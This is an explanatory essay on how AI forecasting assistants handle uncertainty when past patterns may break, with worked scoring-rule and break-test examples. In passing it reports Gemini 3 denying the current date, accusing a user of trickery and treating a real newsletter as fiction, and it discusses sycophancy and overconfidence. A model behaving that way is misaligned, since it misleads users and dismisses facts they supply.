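# How an AI forecasting assistant should behave when the past may no longer predict the future

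## What a forecasting assistant does and what honest uncertainty means

An AI forecasting assistant is a language model that people ask about future events, such as who will win an election or where inflation will stand next spring. It replies with a probability or a range of values, based largely on how similar events turned out in the past. General chatbots do this, and several start-ups now sell systems built mainly for forecasting. The approach works as long as outcomes keep arising in the same way as before. It is harder to decide what the assistant should do, and what it should tell the user, when that may no longer be true.

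Suppose a country has held its currency at 8 to the US dollar for 20 years, an arrangement called a peg. An importer there who will owe a supplier dollars next year asks an assistant whether the peg will survive the next 12 months.

The peg's 20-year record is evidence against a high yearly risk of breaking. If the peg had an even chance of breaking each year, its chance of lasting this long would have been about one in a million. At a 10% yearly risk, it would have been only 12%. But at a 5% yearly risk it would have been 36%, so the importer can't tell from the record whether the peg is close to unbreakable or fails in one year out of twenty.

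A second problem comes from how a central bank maintains a peg. It buys its own currency with foreign reserves whenever sellers outnumber buyers, so the rate doesn't move while the reserves last. A chart of the exchange rate is therefore as flat in the week before the reserves run out as in a year when they are full. Next year's rate depends on the state of the reserves, interest rates abroad and the government's willingness to put up with the pain of defending the peg, none of which the chart shows.

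### Base rates and regimes

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in past cases judged similar to the present one. Those past cases are the *reference class*, and several classes could apply to the peg. Its own history gives zero breaks in 20 years. All the world's pegs over the past half-century, counted year by year, would give a higher rate, since some of them broke. Pegs whose central banks had just lost half their reserves would presumably give a still higher rate, but from far fewer cases. No formula picks the right class, and a narrower class resembles the present case more closely but contains less data.

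A *regime* is a period in which the same process produces the outcomes, so its past is a guide to its future. A *regime change* is a lasting change in that process, and statisticians call its trace in the data a *structural break*. Newspapers use "regime change" for the fall of a government, but either kind of change can happen without the other. A coup may leave the central bank, its reserves and the currency peg unchanged, while a doubling of interest rates abroad can destabilize a peg even if the government stays in office.

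The timing of a regime change also depends on the process being forecast. The exchange rate changes regime when the peg breaks, because the market then sets a price that the central bank used to fix. The yearly risk of a break can change earlier. If reserves begin to drain, that risk might rise from 5% to 30% while the rate stays at 8, and an assistant that watches only the rate will miss the change.

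### Distributions, calibration and scores

Suppose the importer asks instead what the rate will be in a year. "Eight to the dollar" is a *point prediction*, a single value with no indication of how far off it may be. A *forecast distribution* spreads probability over all the values the outcome may take. A simplified one might put 90% on a rate of 8 and 10% on 12. That 10% is in the *tail*, the unlikely high or low end of the distribution, which matters most to someone who owes dollars. The *horizon*, the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome, is 12 months.

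*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome can't establish it. If the assistant gives a currency peg a 10% chance of breaking and the peg holds, that result was already 90% likely by the assistant's own estimate. Checking whether the 10% was accurate takes many such forecasts.

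Calibration isn't enough on its own. If 10 out of 100 currency pegs break within a year, a forecaster who gave every peg a 10% chance of breaking is perfectly calibrated. So is a forecaster who gave 80 of the pegs a 2.5% chance and the other 20 a 40% chance, if two pegs in the first group and eight in the second break. The second forecast is much more useful to anyone holding one of the currencies, because it shows which pegs are more likely to break.

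A scoring rule folds both qualities into one number. The oldest in common use is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

A forecast of 90% that the peg survives scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ if the peg survives and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ if it breaks, where a lower score is better.

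The *logarithmic score* looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\ln(p_{\text{what happened}})$$

On the logarithmic score, the same forecast gets $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ if the peg survives and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$ if it breaks. Lower is again better, though some platforms flip the sign. The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. If the peg breaks, a forecaster who gave that a 0.1% chance instead of 1% does slightly worse on the Brier score (0.998 against 0.980) but much worse on the logarithmic score (6.9 against 4.6).

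For a whole forecast distribution there is the *CRPS*, or continuous ranked probability score. Write $F(x)$ for the forecast probability that the value comes out at or below $x$, and $y$ for the value that did come out:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 where $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so the formula adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. A forecast that puts 90% on a rate of 8 and 10% on 12 scores $(0.9-0)^2 \times 4 = 3.24$ if the actual rate is 12 and $(0.9-1)^2 \times 4 = 0.04$ if it is 8. For a point prediction, the CRPS equals the distance between forecast and outcome, so "eight to the dollar" would score 4 if the actual rate is 12 and 0 if it is 8.

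All three are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true belief. The Brier score shows why in a line or two. Let the forecaster's true belief be $q$ and the probability it states be $p$. Its expected score is

$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is smallest when $p = q$, so reporting a probability above or below $q$ can only worsen the expected score.

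Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a developer scored forecasts by the plain distance between probability and outcome, without squaring it. If a model's actual estimate were 90%, its expected penalty would be 0.18 for stating 90% but only 0.10 for stating 100%, so training on that rule would teach the model to overstate its certainty.

### How good the forecasts are now

The specialised systems usually wrap a frontier model in a program, called a scaffold, which has the model run searches and work through sub-questions before it gives a number. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one run. Alexander asked the forecaster built by FutureSearch, a start-up, how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It returned 7%, with 212 sources, after five minutes and $8 in credits.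 A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%. A human *superforecaster*, someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be making the same mistake, and the question won't be settled until 2040.

An AI system can work out base rates for nearly every part of a question by counting past cases, whereas a person who lacks the time to count them falls back on judgment. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) calls this AI's main advantage over people. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, also lists occasional overconfidence among AI's remaining flaws. The advantage in base rates depends on the regime lasting, and some designers openly assume that it will. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs its in-house bots on a prompt that asks the model for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario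 each for Yes and No. The prompt then advises putting extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice on average, but it may be terrible advice for a currency peg with draining reserves.

AI forecasting bots perform very strongly on current tournament questions. Metaculus's FutureEval series compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

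Metaculus calculates these points from the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap corresponds to the professionals giving the actual outcome a probability of about 61% when the bots gave it 50%, while a gap of 0.26 points is negligible.

Individual results vary within teams, however. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. A user who picks an arbitrary bot doesn't get the performance of the top ten. General chatbots also lag, by about six months according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

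The other main benchmark is ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that its best model in October 2025, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and still trailed the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lower p-values are compatible with either equality or a modest human lead.

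*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected that this comparison captures human forecasting at only one point in time. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, which isn't how they normally work. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was given, so a good score on such questions may show little more than an ability to copy an accurate price.

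The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both points seem to me fair criticisms of leaderboards of this kind. They apply less to FutureEval, where the professionals make new forecasts each season and Metaculus hides those forecasts from the bots. The evidence that the best bots nearly match the professionals looks solid for the kinds of questions used in FutureEval.

Those questions mostly have short horizons. The spring 2026 set covered events between January and May of that year, with typical questions asking how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. ForecastBench admits a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after submission. Suppose the process behind a typical question has a 5% chance of changing in any year. The chance of a change is then about 0.6% over six weeks and about 40% over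 ten years. Of the 99 questions on which Metaculus compared bots and professionals in the spring, we would expect fewer than one to be affected. A bot that ignored such changes would score almost as well in the tournament, but its forecasts for 2036 could be badly wrong.

AI itself is the one field where change has come fast enough to show up anyway. Alexander notes that top forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated its progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated underestimates are harder to attribute to luck.

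### What developers ask for, and the two ways to fail

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents cover uncertainty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, asks for calibrated uncertainty grounded in evidence and sound reasoning. Claude should convey beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when the evidence conflicts with what official bodies say. This matters for the importer, since a central bank will normally insist that its peg is safe until the day the peg breaks. The document also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty, and calls them "epistemic cowardice".

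OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion through different reasoning. It tells the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, and refers to a separate section, "Express uncertainty". It treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. An assistant would break that rule if it knew the reserves were collapsing but quoted only the 20-year record.

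Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user wants or believes without new evidence. The document's section on sycophancy requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the claim that the peg can't break in "Since the peg can't break, how should I pay my supplier?"

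Under OpenAI's October 2025 text, a developer can override the default of honesty with an explicit instruction, subject to OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic, by contrast, lets a business deploying Claude keep it off a subject, but does not let the business have it give users false information that could deceive them. A currency broker could therefore tell Claude not to discuss devaluation, but could not tell it to call the peg safe. Both companies admit that their models don't yet fully follow these documents.

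The two documents guard against opposite failures. Overconfidence means stating more confidence than the evidence supports: "the peg has held for 20 years and will hold." *Over-hedging* means stating less confidence than the evidence supports, or staying vague to avoid being wrong: "currency markets are unpredictable and anything could happen." The second may sound more modest, but it is no more honest. The scoring rules put a price on each. For an assistant whose evidence supports a 90% chance that the peg survives, the expected scores are:

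| Stated chance of survival | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 99.9% | 0.100 | 0.692 |
| 100% | 0.100 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a noncommittal 50% is by far the worst answer, and false certainty is barely penalized. Under the logarithmic score, 99.9% and 50% are about equally bad, and a forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty if it is wrong. A developer's choice of scoring rule therefore affects which failure is discouraged, and there is a good case for using the logarithmic score for rare, expensive events like the end of a currency peg.

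An assistant can also over-hedge in a subtler way, by giving a number but attaching the same doubt to everything. In the example of the 100 pegs, a model that has learned to warn about regime change might give every peg a 10% chance of breaking. It would be right on average, with a mean Brier score of 0.09. The forecaster who separated the 20 shaky pegs from the 80 solid ones gets a better mean score, 0.0675, and can tell the importer whether this peg is shaky or solid.

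## Judging whether past patterns still hold

Before an assistant quotes the peg's 20-year record to the importer, it has to judge whether the process that produced that record is still operating. How it can judge this depends on where the evidence is. Sometimes the change already shows in the figures, and statistical tests can detect it. Sometimes the change is under way but doesn't yet show in the figures being forecast, as when a central bank's reserves are draining while the exchange rate stays fixed. And sometimes the change happened after the model's training data end, so the model doesn't know about it even if it was widely reported.

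### Changes since the training data end

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its training cutoff. It has no information about anything later unless it can search the web or the prompt supplies newer facts. Suppose the cutoff was in January and the importer asks in December. At a 5% yearly risk, the chance that the peg has already broken by then is 4.6%. If the model answers from memory about "the next 12 months", it is forecasting over the 23 months from its cutoff to the end of that period, for which the risk is 9.4%.

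Models don't always allow for this gap. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Google's Gemini 3 had training data only through 2024 and, at first, no internet connection. It denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, and accepted the date only once it could look it up. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case in which the model, when given a nonfiction newsletter about recent events to edit, treated the text as fiction in its reasoning because it was dated 2025.

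These anecdotes are about an older model and don't show how common the problem is. But if the importer mentions that the peg broke in June, a forecasting model with this problem may dismiss the most important fact in the conversation because it conflicts with the training data.

The assistant should first check today's date to see how much time has passed since its data ends. It should then look up the latest exchange rate and central bank reserves, noting the day each figure refers to, since official statistics appear with a delay. Next, it should search recent news for decisions that the figures don't reflect yet, such as new limits on buying foreign currency. An assistant that can't search should at least forecast over 23 months instead of 12.

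### Changes that already show in the data

One standard tool here is the *Chow test*, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It tests whether a relationship changed at one particular date. The analyst fits one model to the whole period, then separate models to the data before and after the date, and compares the sums of squared errors (SSR) they leave:

$$F = \frac{(\text{SSR}_{\text{whole}} - \text{SSR}_{\text{before}} - \text{SSR}_{\text{after}})/k}{(\text{SSR}_{\text{before}} + \text{SSR}_{\text{after}})/(n - 2k)}$$

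Here $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of coefficients in the model. Suppose the central bank lost 2, 3, 2 and 3 billion dollars of reserves in the four months before interest rates rose abroad, and 5, 6, 5 and 6 billion in the four months after. The simplest model is a constant average, so $k = 1$. A single average of 4 gives an SSR of 20, while separate averages of 2.5 and 5.5 give an SSR of 1 each, or 2 in total. Then $F = 18/(2/6) = 54$, far above the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the rate of loss has very probably changed.

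Eight figures keep the arithmetic short but are too few to rely on. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), which describes software that combines several break tests with a language model's explanations, sets a minimum of 20 observations for this test.

The Chow test is valid only if the analyst chose the date for a reason outside the data, such as the rise in foreign interest rates. Anyone who tries many dates and reports the best one will often find breaks in pure noise. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The remedy is to take the largest test statistic over all candidate dates and compare it with a stricter threshold. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, credit Richard Quandt with suggesting the use of the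 maximum in 1960 and Donald Andrews with the general treatment of the problem in 1993.

The *Bai–Perron method*, from 1998, finds several breaks at unknown dates. It fits the model to the segments in every possible division of the series, subject to a minimum segment length, and chooses the division with the smallest total SSR. Twenty years of monthly data contain at most 28,920 segments, so a computer can fit each one once and then search for the best combination. To decide how many breaks there are, the analyst tests for one, splits the series there, tests each part again, and stops when no further break is significant.

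*Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund, 2021) describes software for finding breaks, which has critical values for minimum segment lengths of between 5% and 25% of the sample. On 20 years of monthly data, a 15% minimum rules out finding any break in the last 36 months, and even a 5% minimum rules out the last 12. The method is therefore good for dating an old break but nearly useless to a forecaster who needs to know whether one happened last quarter.

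Statistical analysis can date an old break to within a few weeks. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) dates a break in New England's electricity demand to 14 September 2008, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 25 September. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt during that interval, which suggests a cause but doesn't prove it.

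Different methods can also disagree about the same series. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applied a break-finding algorithm called PELT to Canadian inflation and found breaks in February 2021 and January 2024. A second test, a version of the CUSUM method described below, found no significant instability (p = 0.275). The paper attributes the disagreement to the second test's low power to detect short-lived spikes, and gives more weight to PELT. That is reasonable, but if an assistant had run only one of the tests, what it told its user would have depended on which one it chose.

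#### CUSUM, worked by hand

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, suits an assistant better because it runs as the data arrive. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. To detect an upward shift, it keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$

The term $x_t$ is the latest observation, in standard deviations from the old mean. Subtracting 0.5 pulls the total down while nothing has changed, and the floor at zero stops a long quiet spell from cancelling out new evidence. Suppose the alarm sounds when the total passes 4, and five observations come in:

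| Observation | $x_t$ | Calculation | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.5 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 5.4 |

The alarm triggers at the fifth observation. A rule that flags only values more than three standard deviations from the mean would have flagged none of them. The total was last zero at observation 1, so the best guess is that the shift began at observation 2.

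A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation that becomes very simple when the subtracted constant is 0.5. Write $b$ for the threshold plus 1.166. Then the average number of observations is

$$\text{between false alarms: } 2(e^{b} - b - 1) \qquad \text{to detect a shift of one standard deviation: } 2(e^{-b} + b - 1)$$

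| Threshold | Observations between false alarms | Observations to detect a one-SD shift | Observations to detect a half-SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | 27 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 38 |

Each step up in the threshold roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds only about two observations to the delay in detecting a one-SD shift. That delay matters more when data arrive slowly. With monthly figures, a threshold of 4 gives one false alarm every 28 years but takes eight months to detect a real shift, which is most of the period covered by a 12-month forecast.

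CUSUM works best for detecting small, lasting shifts. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares it with the rule that flags single values beyond three standard deviations (SD). With a threshold of 5 and checks for both rises and falls, CUSUM needs about 10 observations to detect a one-SD shift, while the simpler rule needs 44. The simpler rule is slightly faster for a three-SD shift, needing 2.0 observations compared with 2.6 for CUSUM, so it makes sense to run both.

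All these figures assume that the observations are independent, which economic data rarely are. According to Bourazas, if half of each month's deviation carries over into the next, a chart designed to give one false alarm per 200 observations gives one per 38. The standard fix is to fit a model that accounts for the carry-over and run CUSUM on its forecast errors. An assistant that makes regular forecasts could run CUSUM on its own errors.

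Some breaks are obvious without a test once they have happened. US unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020, and a model fitted to earlier data had no way to anticipate it. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting application, tuned its models on data up to early 2010 and evaluated them on the years to 2025, and this jump dominated the errors.

### Changes that have not reached the data: US inflation in 2021

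By December 2020, inflation in the United States had been mostly low and stable for nearly four decades. Consumer prices then rose at an average annualized rate of 6.93% over 2021. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) tries to explain why almost nobody expected this.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters' inflation forecasts averaged 3.89% for the year, and the Congressional Budget Office's averaged 2.65%. The Federal Reserve's projections, which use a slightly different price index, averaged 3.83%. These averages overstate the forecasters' foresight because they include revisions made during the surge. The Survey's February figure was 2.48%, and the Budget Office's was 1.9%. In June, when prices were rising at an annualized 10.11%, the Blue Chip consensus of business economists was 3.3%.

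Break tests could not have helped, because a test can only find a break inside the data it receives. Every observation up to December 2020 came from the old regime or from the pandemic slump, when inflation had fallen. Stevanović froze the information at that date and had a range of models forecast the next 12 months:

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Plain model, all data since 1960 | 3.52% |
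| Model that switches between a low- and a high-inflation regime | 3.29% |
| Model with gradually changing coefficients | 1.73% |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00% |
| Plain model plus its errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% |
| Plain model plus its average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00% |
| Plain model re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.19% |
| Plain model weighted towards months with similar oil-price growth | 7.82% |
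| **Actual** | **6.93%** |

The regime-switching model included a high-inflation regime but assigned it almost no probability, because nothing in the recent data pointed to it. The machine-learning models had access to about 128 economic series and still did worse than the plain model.

That plain model predicts each month's inflation from the previous month's figure and the previous month's error. Its longer forecasts drift towards $\alpha/(1-\rho)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\rho$ measures how much of one month's inflation carries into the next. Estimated on all the data since 1960, $\alpha$ is 0.49 and $\rho$ is 0.86, so the forecasts drift towards about 3.5%. Estimated on 1973–80 alone, $\alpha$ is 0.83 and $\rho$ is 0.90, so they climb towards 8.3%. Both versions have the same form and start from the same month, so they differ only in the data used to estimate them. The years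 1973–80 make up only 96 of the 732 months in the full sample, so the calmer decades largely determine its estimates.

Each of Stevanović's three corrections gives the 1970s more influence. The *intercept correction* takes the errors the plain model would have made in 1978–79, when inflation was also rising, and adds them to the 2021 forecast. The *similarity approach* re-estimates the model using only data from 1973–80. The *kernel-weighted* version keeps all the data but gives more weight to months when oil prices were growing about as fast as in December 2020, which leaves the equivalent of about 33 months of data.

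The corrected forecasts got the level of inflation roughly right, but 6.83% came so close to 6.93% because large monthly errors happened to cancel out. The intercept correction predicted 4.75% for June, when the actual figure was 10.11%, and 8.28% for August, when it was 3.41%. A steadier correction, which averages the errors over all 96 starting months in 1973–80, reached only 5.00%.

#### "Experienced" and "young" language models

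People who remembered the 1970s expected more inflation too. In a New York Fed survey in February 2021, Americans over 60 expected 4.0% inflation over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3.0%. Older people's answers were already about half a point higher before the pandemic, so part of this gap is habit. But it widened to nearly two points by the middle of the year.

Stevanović tried to reproduce the effect with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o. Both models received the economic data available in January, April, July and October 2021. Some prompts described the model as an economist who had worked since the early 1970s, some as one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and some included no biography. Five runs of each combination produced 120 forecasts.

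In January the "experienced" economists predicted average inflation of 3.87%, and the "young" ones predicted 2.42%. In April the averages were 5.33% and 3.63%, and by October the gap had shrunk to 0.38 points. In the written reasoning, the experienced persona treated 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation, while the young one dismissed it as noise because money growth after 2008 had not led to inflation.

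Both models had trained on text written after 2021, so their forecasts may have drawn on the actual outcome. Stevanović argues that this should raise all the personas' forecasts equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. That may not hold, because the experienced persona's prompt mentions the OPEC oil embargo and the stagflation of the 1970s, terms that also appear in later articles about 2021. Stevanović acknowledges the risk but replies that the gap shrank over the year, which leaked knowledge would not cause.

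Even if he is right, the experiment doesn't show that the experienced persona forecasts better. A model prompted to remember the 1970s would probably predict higher inflation in a quiet year as well. More important for an assistant, the same model's forecast changed by about one and a half points, with the same data, depending on which decade the prompt brought up. An assistant could use this by running the forecast under several histories and comparing the answers.

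#### Would anyone have picked the 1970s at the time?

One objection is that the right analogy is easy to choose once the outcome is known. In December 2020, the years after the 2008 financial crisis looked like a good precedent. Those years had also followed a deep recession and had very low interest rates and rapid money growth, yet inflation had stayed low. The "young" persona chose 2010–12 as its analogy for this reason.

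Stevanović answers with several checks. Of 56 alternative windows for the similarity approach, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of years. He also used the first oil shock to forecast 1979, when inflation averaged 12.45%. The plain model predicted 8.00% and the intercept correction 12.92%. He says that in May 2021, having lived through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia, he used the same analogy and forecast much higher inflation than anyone else did.

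These checks help, but they leave much of the objection unanswered. The intercept correction predicts negative inflation for 2021 if it uses errors from 1974–75 instead of 1978–79. The kernel-weighted version, which selects precedents automatically, predicted 7.71% for 1979, which was less accurate than making no correction. Stevanović's warning signs for December 2020 include the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure, which the bank did not publish until January 2022.

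The biggest gap is the choice of test years. Inflation surged in both 1979 and 2021, so any method that raises the forecast will look good in those years. A fair test would also include years when someone might have invoked the 1970s but inflation stayed low, and would count the harm from false alarms. Stevanović writes that the corrections worked because the episode "did, in fact, resemble the 1970s", and leaves a systematic way of choosing precedents to future research.

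### Signs that come from causes

Without figures from the new regime, an assistant has to look at what produces the outcome and ask whether any of that has changed.

A change of rules or policy is the clearest sign that a past pattern may no longer hold. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained, in what is now called the *Lucas critique*, why such a change can ruin a forecast even when the model fitted the old data well. A statistical relationship partly reflects how people behave under the existing policy. When the policy changes, people change their behaviour, and the relationship changes too.

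Lucas's target was the belief that a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Suppose unemployment $u$ is 5% when inflation $\pi$ matches what people expect, $\pi^e$, and half a point lower for every point of surprise inflation:

$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

While the central bank aims for 2% inflation and people expect 2%, unemployment $u$ and inflation $\pi$ will follow the line $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$. A forecaster who trusts that line will predict that 6% inflation brings unemployment down to 3%. But if the bank announces a target of 6%, people come to expect 6%, so the inflation no longer surprises them and unemployment stays at 5%. The forecaster could not have learned this from any amount of data collected under the old policy, because expectations never changed during that time.

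Governments usually announce rule changes, which helps forecasters. New Zealand, for example, introduced a subsidy for electric cars and later repealed it. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) looks for breaks in car registrations using the Bai–Perron method with a minimum segment of ten months. That works for studying the past, but a forecaster could have read about the repeal in the news and had no reason to wait ten months for a test. Buyers could have read about it too, and people who know a subsidy is about to end have good reason to buy early.

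A second sign is that a quantity has reached a limit, or that a limit no longer applies. Suppose the importer's central bank has 44 billion dollars of reserves left. At the old loss of 2.5 billion a month, the reserves would last nearly 18 months, but at the new rate of 5.5 billion they will last only eight. The importer's bill is due in 12 months, so the peg can't last until then unless something changes. The same check applies to any steady growth, which forecasters often extend past the point where something has to stop it.

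The 1973 oil embargo is a geopolitical example of a past pattern that stopped holding. Arab producers had tried an embargo in 1967, during the Six-Day War, and it failed, largely because the United States had idle wells and could pump more. A forecaster relying on that record in 1973 would have expected another failure. But American fields had been producing at full capacity since 1972, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. A forecaster could not have detected the loss of spare capacity from past prices, but could have detected it from production figures, which were public.

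People also adapt to a pattern once they know about it. If currency traders can work out that the reserves defending a peg will last eight months, they will sell early to avoid being last, and the peg will break sooner. Any published forecast that people can make money from has this problem to some degree.

Finally, the inputs to a forecast may lie outside the range in which anyone has observed the pattern. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (Xue, 2026) gives an example from the German electricity market. Between 2015 and 2017, wind and solar output rose 2.94 standard deviations above its 2012–14 level. The correlation between the price at a given hour and the price at the same hour the day before fell from 0.70 to 0.51. But the correlation between changes in price and changes in net demand, meaning demand minus wind and solar output, was 0.79, compared with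 0.76 before. The market still worked the same way, so forecasts based on net demand remained reliable while those based on yesterday's price got worse.

Xue turns this into an automatic check. The system measures how unusual the current combination of inputs is compared with the training data. If it is more unusual than 95% of that data, the system gives less weight to the part of the forecast based on old patterns and relies on the causal link. On the German data, this gave a mean squared error of about 0.18 after the shift, compared with 0.40 for the conventional model with the best past accuracy out of 96.

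In Xue's companion experiment on artificial data, the models' accuracy before the shift was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy after it (a rank correlation of 0.08). An assistant therefore can't assume that the method with the best track record will be the best one after a shift. But Xue knew which causal link to build in, and on most political questions nobody knows that with much confidence.

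### The case for staying with the base rate

There are so many possible signs of a regime change that an assistant can find a reason to expect one in almost any question, and it will usually be wrong. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff named their 2009 history of financial crises *This Time Is Different* after the claim people kept making before crashes, that the old rules about debt no longer applied. They picked cases that ended badly, so the book doesn't show how often such claims are wrong.

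Most of a change-detection test's alarms can be false even when the test works as designed. Suppose an assistant uses CUSUM with a threshold of 4 to monitor 1,000 monthly series, and 1% of them really change in a given year. It will get about 35 false alarms that year and at most 10 true ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms will be false. The next section covers how much an alarm should change the probability.

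*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports on human forecasters in four years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Less than an hour of training improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The training included looking for comparable past cases, but it also covered other techniques, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from base rates.

Among statistical methods, plain extrapolation of the past is hard to beat. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) compared a neural network and a tree-based machine-learning method with a classical statistical baseline on M4, a large public collection of time series. The baseline had the lowest error in nine of the ten settings. The learned models were small, and larger ones might do better.

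Expecting a break can also make a forecast worse even when a break has occurred. In Stevanović's comparison, the model with gradually changing coefficients was the only one explicitly set to allow for a change in January 2020. It adapted to the low inflation of the pandemic's first year and predicted 1.73% inflation for 2021, about half the plain model's 3.52%. Something had changed, but allowing for that didn't help without some idea of what had changed and in which direction.

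Metaculus advises its bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which is a sensible place to start. An assistant should depart from the status quo when it can name a cause, say which way that cause pushes the outcome, and point to a figure or decision that confirms it. For the importer, "reserves will run out in eight months at the current rate" meets that standard, while "markets are nervous" does not.

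Even then, the assistant often needs a different base rate rather than none. Stevanović's corrections all still forecast from the past, but they use the 1970s as the reference class instead of the whole period since 1960. Similarly, an assistant that sees the reserves draining can base its forecast on what happened to other pegs whose central banks were running out of reserves, rather than on this peg's 20 quiet years.

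## Combining the old pattern with the possibility of change

An assistant usually can't be sure whether to use the base rate from the peg's own record or the one from pegs in trouble, so it should weight each by the probability that it applies:

$$P(\text{event}) = (1 - q) \times p_{\text{old}} + q \times p_{\text{new}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the regime has changed, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the chance of the event if it hasn't, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the chance if it has. For the importer, the event is the peg breaking within 12 months, and the new regime is one in which the central bank struggles to pay to defend the peg.

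### What 20 quiet years are worth

The usual starting point for $p_{\text{old}}$ is *Laplace's rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. Under this rule, if an event has happened in $s$ out of $n$ trials, its chance in the next trial is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The peg has not broken in 20 years, so the chance of a break next year is 1/22, or about 4.5%. The plain frequency, 0/20, would put that chance at zero.

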